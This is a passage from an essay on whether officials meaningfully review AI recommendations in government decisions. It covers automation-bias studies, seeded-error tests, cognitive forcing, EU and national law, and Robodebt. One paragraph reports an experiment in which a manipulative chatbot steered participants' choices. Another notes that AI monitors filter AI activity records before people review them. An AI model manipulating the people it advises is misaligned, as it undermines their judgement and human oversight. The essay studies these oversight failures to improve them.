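None of these figures proves rubber-stamping, because officials who check every recommendation will also accept most of them if most are right. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong. Officials in the first office read every file and override all 40 errors. Officials in the second override 40 recommendations at random because their manager wants to see some disagreement, and would probably catch only one or two errors. Both offices have an override rate of 4%. The useful figure is the share of wrong recommendations that officials reject, which an agency can learn only by testing its officials.

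The accuracy of the advice can also vary with what it recommends. A 2014 evaluation of RisCanvi found that the tool had rated 77% of the inmates who later reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who did not reoffend as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of the inmates rated medium or high did not reoffend. These figures imply that about 110 in every 1,000 inmates reoffended, which gives the following picture:

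| Rating | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Share who reoffended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 85 | 383 | 18% |
| Low | 25 | 507 | 5% |

Inmates rated low risk will very probably not reoffend, but neither will four out of five of those rated higher, so a validator who agrees with a higher rating may help to keep someone in prison who would not have reoffended. The higher rating is still informative, because those inmates are almost four times as likely to reoffend as those rated low. But the 95% agreement rate covers both ratings, which deserve different amounts of trust. The tool has changed since 2014, and AlgorithmWatch found no public data on how well the later version performs.

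Agreement with RisCanvi may well be reasonable. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied it, says it is about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. A study he co-wrote, *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024), tested a machine-learning version. Members of the public, students and specialists, some of whom used RisCanvi at work, estimated the chance that a released prisoner would return to prison within two years. They then saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own. Their revisions moved closer to the algorithm's estimates and were more accurate, and the specialists and students did better than the public. In discussions afterwards, the professionals said they valued the tool for training and for double-checking difficult cases, but would not want it to decide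 alone.

This is good evidence that moving towards an algorithm can improve a prediction. It is weaker evidence about prisons, where the decision has real consequences and staff see the same tool every day. Unlike many officials, participants also had to form their own view before they saw the advice. One of the researchers, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, helped create RisCanvi, though the finding agrees with earlier studies by others.

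### Judges who kept their own habits

Officials do not always come to follow an AI's advice. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail. The law changed how judges set bail but raised the share of defendants released only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their previous habits.

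*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that about 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm in the cases where they overrode its advice on bail, and that most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less to striking events. A high override rate can thus mean that officials are adding errors to good advice. A court that wanted to benefit from both the algorithm and its judges' discretion would need to know which judges had the useful information.

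Kentucky's judges and Poland's caseworkers probably responded differently to software advice largely because their jobs differ. A judge has a public role, long experience of deciding alone and no manager who counts her overrides. She may also face public anger if she releases someone who then commits a crime, but hardly ever if she jails someone who would have done no harm. A caseworker has a queue and must give a reason on a form whenever she disagrees with the software. The same software might therefore determine decisions in one institution and be ignored in another, so an agency cannot assume that its own staff will respond as staff did elsewhere.

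### What experiments found

Experiments can control the advice people receive, which field studies cannot. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. The second experiment found selective adherence, which means that people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a negative prediction about a teacher from an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

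The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and again found no general automation bias, but this time it found no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade as officials forget the scandal, and an agency that tested its staff just after one would get an overly favourable result.

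*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by an AI system. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated by gender and others from one designed to be fair, but both groups were equally likely to follow it. Fair advice made their choices less biased, although their own prejudices still had some effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

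*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested how wrong advice from a language model affects doctors' diagnoses. The trial recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, against about 85% for the doctors whose advice contained no errors, so their training had not been enough to protect them. The trial was small, and half of the recommendations those doctors saw contained errors, far more than a good system would produce. It also had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

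These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers made different comparisons. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer to a machine more than to a human expert. Even if they don't, they may still defer heavily to both. The Joint Research Centre asked whether people could tell fair advice from discriminatory advice, and the Pakistani trial measured how much bad advice lowers performance. Portela and colleagues found that advice from a reasonably accurate tool made people more accurate. All four findings are consistent with people giving considerable weight to advice that looks competent and not being very good at recognising when it is wrong. If so, advice improves decisions when it is better than the official's own judgement and worsens them when it is not.

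None of these experiments supports assuming that officials will notice most bad advice, so an agency that has not tested its own officials should score an advisory system as if most of the system's errors will become decisions. Under that scoring, a tool that drafts replies to routine enquiries still belongs early in the order of delegation, long before one that advises police on which women need protection.

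Language models may increase deference in ways that these studies barely examine. VioGén gave officers a risk level, and they had to find reasons for it themselves. A language model can write a page of reasons, answer an official's objections and draft the letter that carries out the decision. Good reasons make errors easier to find, because the official can check each claim against the file. But she may also mistake fluency for accuracy, and a persuasive argument from the model can lead her to drop a correct objection, a possibility the fictional committee could never rule out.

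### Targeting at high speed

Military targeting decisions have grave consequences and allow very little time. Maven, a US military system from the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One officer reviewing 1,000 targets in that time would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty teams sharing the work around the clock would have almost half an hour for each target, so the pace alone does not prove that nobody checked them.

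One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June).

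Amodei's statement concerns formal authority. It leaves open whether the officers who approved the strike had time to question the target, or had any information about the building from outside the system. If the intelligence was out of date, an officer who checked the recommendation against the same records would have found nothing wrong, like the reviewer who never saw the claimant's text message. The officers would have needed a newer image of the site as well as more time. If somebody ignored a warning, the necessary information had reached a person who could have used it, and more time for each target might have helped.

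## Testing whether officials still decide

Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice in 500 of 10,000 cases and officials override it 60 times. Even if every override is right, they catch only 60 of the 500 errors, or 12%. If 20 of the overrides replace correct advice with a wrong decision, officials catch 8% of the errors and add 20 of their own, so their review reduces wrong decisions only from 500 to 480. The agency can look up the 60 overrides in its records, but it has to check cases independently to find the 500 errors and test its officials to learn why they miss so many.

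### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a recommendation that the agency knows is wrong and inserts among the genuine ones. To make one, a senior caseworker takes a file whose correct outcome is settled, changes one thing in the AI's advice, such as the claimant's income, and puts the case in the normal queue. The agency blocks the resulting decision before it can affect anyone. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's judgement in science, describes similar steps: establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified version and introducing one known change.

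If officials catch 12 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate runs from roughly 7% to 20%, which is imprecise but enough to rule out a true rate of 50%. With 3 caught out of 25, the interval would be about 4% to 30%, and with 48 out of 400, about 9% to 16%. These intervals account only for chance, and they assume that each seeded case is separate evidence. If one official out of ten caught 10 of the 12 errors, the other nine caught only two between them, and the average would not reflect any individual official's catch rate.

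The agency also has to count how often the same officials reject correct advice, since someone who rejects everything will catch every seeded error. Officials who reject 12% of the wrong recommendations and 12% of the right ones can't tell the two apart.

Tests with seeded errors overstate how well officials catch real ones if the seeded errors are easier to spot, or if officials guess that they are being tested. Live records can reveal this. If officials catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, but overrode the AI only 60 times in a period when it made 500 real errors, they caught at most 12% of the real ones. The test also covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

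*Known Good, Known Bad* recommends comparing a neutral instruction with an explicit request to look for errors, and an agency can do the same with its staff. Suppose officials catch 12 of 100 errors in routine work but 70 of 100 when a manager asks them to look for mistakes. They have the skill and information they need, but probably lack the time or a reason to use them. If they catch only 15 when asked to look, the problem is more likely their information or training.

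Test errors should be planted before any software decides what people will see. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. Errors planted among those 50 would test the reviewers but not the filtering that discarded the rest. Published results of planted-error tests in government offices are hard to find. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

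### Independent decisions, time and second reviews

An agency can also ask officials to record their own decision on a random sample of cases before they see the AI's advice, and then let them revise it. Someone who has seen neither answer determines the correct one. The official from the previous section is right in 85% of cases on her own and uses an AI system that is right in 95%. In 2,000 cases, there are 85 in which she is right and the AI is wrong, and 285 in which the AI is right and she is wrong. Suppose she keeps her correct answer in only 20 of the 85 and adopts the AI's answer in 270 of the 285. She ends up with 95 errors, only five fewer than if the agency had simply followed the AI, even though she read every file.

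This test changes the behaviour it measures. In ordinary work she might never have opened those files, so her results may be better than usual. They may also be worse, because she has little reason to take care over a first answer she can revise a minute later. The agency can estimate the difference by giving other officials similar cases with the advice visible from the start.

Time per case is the easiest measure to collect, since the software usually records it already. If a file takes 40 minutes to read and officials approve the recommendation after two, they are not reading the file. A long time proves much less, because a file can stay open while the official answers the telephone, and requiring a minimum time would encourage officials to wait before clicking. It is more useful to compare the time officials spend on sound recommendations with the time they spend on those seeded with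 errors. If they spend no longer on the seeded ones, they have probably not noticed anything odd.

In a second review, another official decides a random sample of the accepted cases from the original documents, without seeing the AI's advice or the first decision. Suppose this official finds 18 wrong decisions in 400. The interval for the error rate is about 3% to 7%, which implies roughly 280 to 700 errors among the 9,940 accepted recommendations. With their 60 overrides, officials therefore caught at most 8% to 17% of all the AI's errors. At 40 minutes a file, the second review takes about 270 hours.

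A second review will miss errors if both officials rely on the same outdated records. It can also report errors where there are none, because two officials may lawfully reach different decisions when the law leaves discretion. The reviewer should therefore record separately whether a decision was wrong and whether she would have made it herself. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) advises agencies to read individual cases closely as well as track correction rates, and to check that reviewers have the authority and time to reject advice.

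### Making people think first

Researchers have tried to improve review with "cognitive forcing", designing tasks so that people have to think before they accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75% of cases. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how often participants identified the right ingredient.

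| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled participants' success rate, but people without AI still did far better. Forcing made no significant difference to success over all the questions, and its three kinds had similar effects. Participants found the system more complex with forcing. A 30-second wait would add only 83 hours to 10,000 cases, but it may be too short for a benefit claim, which takes much longer to examine than a photograph of a meal. If officials first decided each claim independently, at 40 minutes each, that would take more than 6,000 hours.

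Later experiments have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts, with errors planted in three of the five tasks. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The abstract favours the questions about assumptions, but none of the three exercises reduced overreliance significantly compared with the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, those who had examined assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging the AI's work correctly.

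*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested ways to protect people from a manipulative chatbot. Participants in the control group followed 71.7% of its recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When participants also had to write a response to the warning, the rate was not detectably lower than in the control group, though with only 30 people per group, the study could have missed a small benefit. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before accepting advice, failed to reduce the effect of biased AI on decisions about mental health emergencies.

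Changing the form of the advice may work better. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Recommendations from a biased system led both groups to choose the police more often when the case involved an African-American or Muslim man. When the system gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions were as unbiased as those made without AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that warnings reduced the influence of AI bias in experiments set in a medical context.

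These experiments used invented tasks with no real consequences for the participants, and a warning that works once may lose its effect by the thousandth case. An agency can reasonably try any of these measures, but it should repeat the seeded-error test before relying on one. For example, requiring officials to justify their agreement in writing could slow them down without helping them find errors.

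### When advice legally counts as a decision

In the European Union, whether an advisory system is lawful can also depend on how much officials rely on it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Advisory systems appear to fall outside the rule because an official signs the decision.

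The EU Court of Justice's ruling on credit scores, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, showed the limits of this defence. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how the company had calculated her score, it explained only in broad terms, citing trade secrecy, and said its clients made the actual decisions.

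The Court treated the score as a decision in itself, partly because a narrower reading would let companies get around Article 22. If the score were only a preparatory step, the woman could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because it had made no decision. The bank could not give her one either, because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling also depended on the factual finding that lenders drew strongly on the score. The Court relied on the German court's account that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

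An agency whose officials accept 9,940 of 10,000 recommendations looks much like the banks in the SCHUFA case. But officials may accept recommendations after reviewing them properly, so seeded errors and second reviews would give better evidence of how strongly they draw on the advice. The comparison is also weaker if the agency runs the system itself, because it then has the information a claimant needs.

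Guidance on Article 22 addresses such cases more directly. In 2018 an EU working party of data protection authorities said that human oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". In 2020 the UK Information Commissioner's Office advised that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Neither the judgment nor this guidance sets a minimum override rate.

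If Article 22 applies, the decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A public body will usually need such a law. The safeguards must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 prohibits these decisions in principle, so an agency can break it even if nobody has complained.

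### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that requiring a human reviewer can fail to help and can also do harm. Of the 41 policies he surveyed, 20 restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful". According to Green, most research suggests that people can't reliably do what any of these policies expects. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

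His more original argument is that oversight requirements make bad systems acceptable. When critics object that an algorithm is inaccurate or ignores something important, the agency can reply that an official has the final say. The algorithm stays in use, and nobody fixes the fault. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score when sentencing, provided they used their discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it can change a sentence, and that if it can, it needs to be good enough to do so.

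The official also takes the blame when the system is wrong. After a wrong facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed poor detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The people who chose the system had far more influence over that error than the detective did.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they adopt it. The agency first asks whether the use would be unacceptable however accurate the algorithm was. If not, it considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can do most or all of the work when the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In mixed cases people should also decide by default, and the agency may add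 the algorithm only if experiments show that it improves their decisions. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, and monitoring the system once it is in use.

The agency must publish this justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has such a procedure for surveillance technology. City departments may not use the technology until the city council has discussed it publicly and approved it.

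Public approval does not guarantee a good decision. Councillors may lack the expertise to question a supplier's figures, and the procedure could delay a system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff it would help. Green's evidence on reviewers is also more mixed than his conclusion suggests. He acknowledges that child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. This makes it harder to argue that review never works, but does not weaken his claim that an agency should have to prove its own review works. Seeded errors and second reviews are practical ways to prove this.

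### After a failed test

If an agency finds that its officials miss most errors, it can fix the review process, withdraw the AI or acknowledge that it has delegated the decision. The best response depends on whether officials could catch the errors, how much harm the errors do and how well staff would decide without AI.

Repair makes sense when officials find the errors if asked to look and each error is costly. In the opening example, reading all 10,000 files in full would take about 6,330 hours more than approving them in two minutes each. If officials then caught 300 errors instead of 60, each additional error caught would take about 26 hours, or £790 at £30 an hour. That is worth paying to prevent a wrongful benefit termination that does £5,000 of harm, but not to prevent a £40 mistake. The agency can reduce the cost by having officials read in full only the files where the AI recommends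 refusal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends measures that would also make it easier for officials to reject advice, including having them give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, training them with cases known to be wrong, and assuring them that overriding the system will not harm their careers.

Withdrawal is best when the AI makes more errors than staff would without it, or when its errors do serious or irreversible harm and officials can't find them even when they try. During the pandemic, California's employment department used an AI system to detect fraudulent benefit claims. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) reports that the system led to the invalidation of 1.1 million claims, more than half of them legitimate. Srinivasan and Laird advise agencies to adopt criteria for rejecting an AI system, compare it with alternatives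 that don't use AI, and keep reconsidering the choice after deciding to proceed. Agreeing on the criteria early makes it harder for an agency to excuse a failed test because it has already paid for the software. An agency can withdraw the AI only if it still has people who can do the work.

A failed test is not enough to justify withdrawing the AI system. If staff working alone would be wrong in 1,500 of the 10,000 cases, removing a system that is wrong in 500 would triple the number of errors. If the AI is more accurate than staff, if the law leaves little discretion, and if an appeal can undo the harm, the agency should admit that the AI is deciding. Officials who approve 10,000 recommendations a year at two minutes each spend about 333 hours, enough time to re-examine 500 files in full. Those hours would do more good in random checks and appeals.

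Once an agency acknowledges that AI is deciding cases, it needs legal authority for automated decisions. It should also tell people that AI decided their case and let them appeal to a person who starts again from the original documents. The number of appeals is a poor measure of whether this works, because people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* recommends also testing how easy the procedure is to use, how long it takes, how often appeals succeed and whether the same errors recur. A named senior official should be accountable for the system's error rate and have the power to suspend it, so that blame does not fall on a caseworker who had two minutes for each file.

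The agency can also use different responses for different parts of the process. It might acknowledge that AI awards housing benefit, but require a caseworker to decide every refusal from the file before seeing the AI's recommendation.

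## Delegating administrative decisions about individual cases

A housing office that lets AI award benefits but leaves refusals to caseworkers has delegated favourable decisions first. The same reasoning can extend to the rest of administration. A cautious government would start with internal clerical work, then delegate favourable and later unfavourable decisions under fixed rules, and leave discretionary decisions and coercive acts until last.

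| Group | Example | Who bears the harm of a mistake | Who is likely to report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal clerical work | Sorting applications by subject | Mostly the office, through delay | Staff who receive the wrong file |
| 2. Favourable decisions under fixed rules | Renewing a parking permit | The public purse, sometimes third parties | Hardly anyone |
| 3. Unfavourable decisions under fixed rules | Stopping a benefit because savings exceed a limit | The claimant | The claimant, if she understands the decision |
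| 4. Decisions with discretion | Judging whether someone is fit to run a care home | The applicant or the public | Either, though neither may be able to prove it |
| 5. Coercive acts | Detaining a migrant before removal | The detainee | The detainee, from a cell |

Some of these boundaries hold up better than others.

### Clerical work and decisions

An agency can delegate clerical work early if someone later in the process would notice a mistake. If software sends a housing claim to the pensions team, the pensions team sends it back. But if every mismatch between two databases produces a letter demanding money, matching them is in effect deciding the case, even though it looks just as clerical as routing claims.

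The EU's AI Act draws this boundary by how much a system influences the outcome. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Suppliers must test and document these systems, and authorities must assign competent people to oversee them. A listed system is exempt from these duties if it performs only a narrow procedural task or otherwise doesn't materially influence the decision, unless it profiles people. A tool that sorts claims by postcode would probably be exempt, but one that ranks claimants by their likelihood of fraud would not.

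The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as migration and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until December 2027, the Act's high-risk safeguards do not cover an authority's automated benefit decisions, though data protection law still applies.

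The United States uses a similar test for federal agencies. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even when a person oversees the decision. Agencies must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train their operators. People affected should have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would seriously impede critical operations, and the memorandum does not bind the states, which make most decisions about food aid and unemployment benefits.

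### Grants and refusals

A wrong decision may go unreported for longer when it harms someone other than the applicant. If software approves an extension that blocks a neighbour's fire escape, the owner has no reason to complain, and the neighbour may learn of the mistake only when building starts. A tenant whose benefit is wrongly stopped knows within days, because the money doesn't arrive.

Suppose each system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. If 400 of the 1,000 wronged tenants complain, the agency learns there is a problem. But it may hear nothing about the 1,000 bad permits and conclude that the permit system is flawless. A random check of 2,000 permits would find about 20 mistakes, so an agency that begins by delegating favourable decisions needs such checks from the first day.

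Governments should still delegate favourable decisions before unfavourable ones when a mistake would cost only public money, but not when a wrongly granted permission would put other people in danger. Granting a coach licence is a favourable decision under fixed rules, but governments should delegate it much later than granting a parking permit, because the system could overlook a driver's epilepsy.

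Finnish law makes almost exactly this distinction. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), the decision by which a Finnish state agency introduced automation for jobseekers, explains that an authority may automate a decision about a person only if she can seek full correction from that authority or from one that shares responsibility for the data. This condition does not apply if the decision grants her claim and concerns nobody else. Granting a parking permit would fall under that exception, but approving the extension beside the fire escape would not.

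Correcting an error can take more steps than this suggests. The KEHA Centre automates employment statements, which other bodies use to decide on unemployment benefit. A jobseeker can't appeal against the statement, but she can ask the employment authority to reconsider it. Otherwise she has to wait for the benefit decision, request a version that she can appeal against, and take that to an appeals board and perhaps the Insurance Court. Someone without income may give up long before the process ends.

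Taking back a mistaken grant can also do as much harm as a wrongful refusal. A family that has spent an overpayment on rent cannot easily return it, and German law restricts the withdrawal of payments that people have relied on in good faith. An agency that automates awards should treat most of the overpayments it causes as lost and count them in the cost of delegation. If it uses software to recover them, it has moved from the second group to the third.

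### Fixed rules and discretion

Germany draws its legal boundary between the third and fourth groups. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, which dates from 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a legal provision permits this and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". A margin of appreciation is room to judge whether the facts meet a vague legal standard, such as whether an exam answer deserves a pass, with only limited court review.

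A fixed rule gives reviewers a standard to check decisions against. If a benefit stops when savings exceed £16,000, anyone with the bank statement can tell whether the system was right. If the law lets an official stop the benefit "where appropriate", two careful reviewers may disagree, and neither can show that the AI made a mistake. Seeded errors and second reviews then provide much weaker evidence.

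Section 35a has led to little full automation in practice. In *Germany*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) name only broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as practical examples of fully automated decisions. The tax and social security codes are less strict and allow automation unless something about the case calls for an official. A tax return goes to an official if risk software flags it, a random check selects it or the taxpayer asks for this on the form. Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops the ban on automating discretionary decisions, but requires regular checks of the algorithms and a person to give advice and hold hearings. Austria requires a human to approve every administrative decision, though a 2026 draft published by the Austrian Parliament would allow full automation.

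The line between decisions that need judgement and those that don't is also blurry. Finland excludes matters that need case-by-case judgement from automation, but according to the KEHA Centre, an authority may automate decisions under a vaguely worded provision if it has an established practice of deciding certain types of case the same way. Officials can also handle the part of a case that needs judgement and leave the rest to software. Turning discretion into programmed rules makes decisions predictable, but people with unusual circumstances may lose the individual attention that the legislature intended them to have.

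Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, warns agencies about this risk in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026). The note lists decisions that require judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or has made "reasonable efforts". Senate committees will examine whether a proposed system would apply preset criteria to matters that officials should decide on their merits. An agency that wants to automate such a decision should first get advice from the Attorney-General's Department. Any system that makes decisions under legislation needs express legal authority, and the law must name an office-holder who is ultimately responsible for those decisions.

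The technical case against letting software exercise discretion has weakened. Germany and Finland wrote their rules with programmed logic in mind, and the KEHA Centre and Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, use no learning AI for automated decisions. Current language models can weigh a doctor's letter against a vague standard, often well, although Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer consider terms such as "prevailing public interest" beyond what algorithms can handle. The results are still hard to check. A person who loses her livelihood because of a judgement may also reasonably want it to have been made by someone who can be held accountable.

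These objections carry less weight when the AI can use discretion only in a person's favour. A system that waives a £20 late fee because someone was in hospital uses discretion, but its mistakes would do far less harm than those of a system that stops benefits under a fixed rule. An agency should delegate small concessions like this before the third group, if the law allows it and random checks show that people in similar situations get similar treatment.

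### Detention and other coercion

Detention decisions come last because a successful appeal can't give back the time someone has already spent in custody. An agency can suspend a fine during an appeal or repay it with interest. Detention also makes it harder to find a lawyer and collect documents. Some constitutions are a further barrier to delegation. Germany's, for example, allows only judges to decide whether to detain someone and for how long.

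The boundary applies to the decision to detain, not to all the work around it. Warning staff that a person's authorised detention ends at midnight, for example, is clerical work that could prevent unlawful imprisonment. An agency could delegate it to software very early.

Stopping someone's only income can also come close to coercion. Under Australia's targeted compliance framework, welfare recipients can lose their payments if they miss obligations such as appointments. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that some of the most severe automated penalties would resume in late October, more than two years after the government began suspending them because of IT errors and failures to implement social security policy. The employment department promised system changes, better guidance and training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown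 how it had dealt with unlawful decisions. The suspension is evidence that a government can take such a power back from software, but also that repairs may take years.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme would have looked like a fairly safe delegation if judged only by how much discretion it involved. Calculating an overpayment follows fixed rules, and the software did only basic arithmetic.

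Australian welfare payments depend on a person's income in each fortnight. Compliance staff used to investigate when tax records showed more income than a recipient had reported, and they could require employers to supply pay records. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. The government piloted an automated version of these checks in 2015 and expanded it in 2016, and the system was soon starting up to 20,000 reviews a week. It divided a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights and assumed she had earned that amount in each.

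Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The averaged figure would entitle her to only A$50 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had been overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and owed A$5,850, when in fact she owed nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but people who claim unemployment benefit seldom have them.

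The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. The agency asked the recipient to confirm or correct the tax office's figure online. If she didn't reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to an old address, the system averaged her income. It could do the same if she confirmed the yearly total, which was often correct. To escape the debt, she had to find payslips or bank statements from up to six years earlier. The agency kept its power to ask employers for records but mostly stopped using it.

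When approving a settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. According to evidence given to the Commission, the scheme had a net cost of about A$565 million.

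People had warned the government from the start. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging did not comply with the law, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal mentioned neither averaging nor any need to change the law. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department about the harm to recipients. The same year, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients could not cite them. A law firm reached the same conclusion in 2018, but the department left the firm's advice in draft. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized, took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that it had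 no valid basis for her debt.

The Royal Commission's report of July 2023 called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal". Commissioner Catherine Holmes found that officials had misled the Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017, and she referred several people for possible civil or criminal action. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*, the report made 56 recommendations, including one for a consistent legal framework for automation with a clear path to review. The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) rightly argues that humans chose Robodebt but automated data-matching made it possible. At the earlier pace of 20,000 cases a year, staff would have needed more than 20 years to reach as many people as the scheme did.

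Better AI would not necessarily have prevented this, because people with the authority to stop the scheme already knew about the legal problem. Today's laws might not have stopped it either. The EU's AI Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so an averaging formula probably falls outside it, even though reclaiming benefits is on the high-risk list. Germany's ban on automated discretion would not have applied. German authorities must also consider important facts that a person supplies and the automated process would miss. This requirement would have helped people who answered the letter, but not those who never received it.

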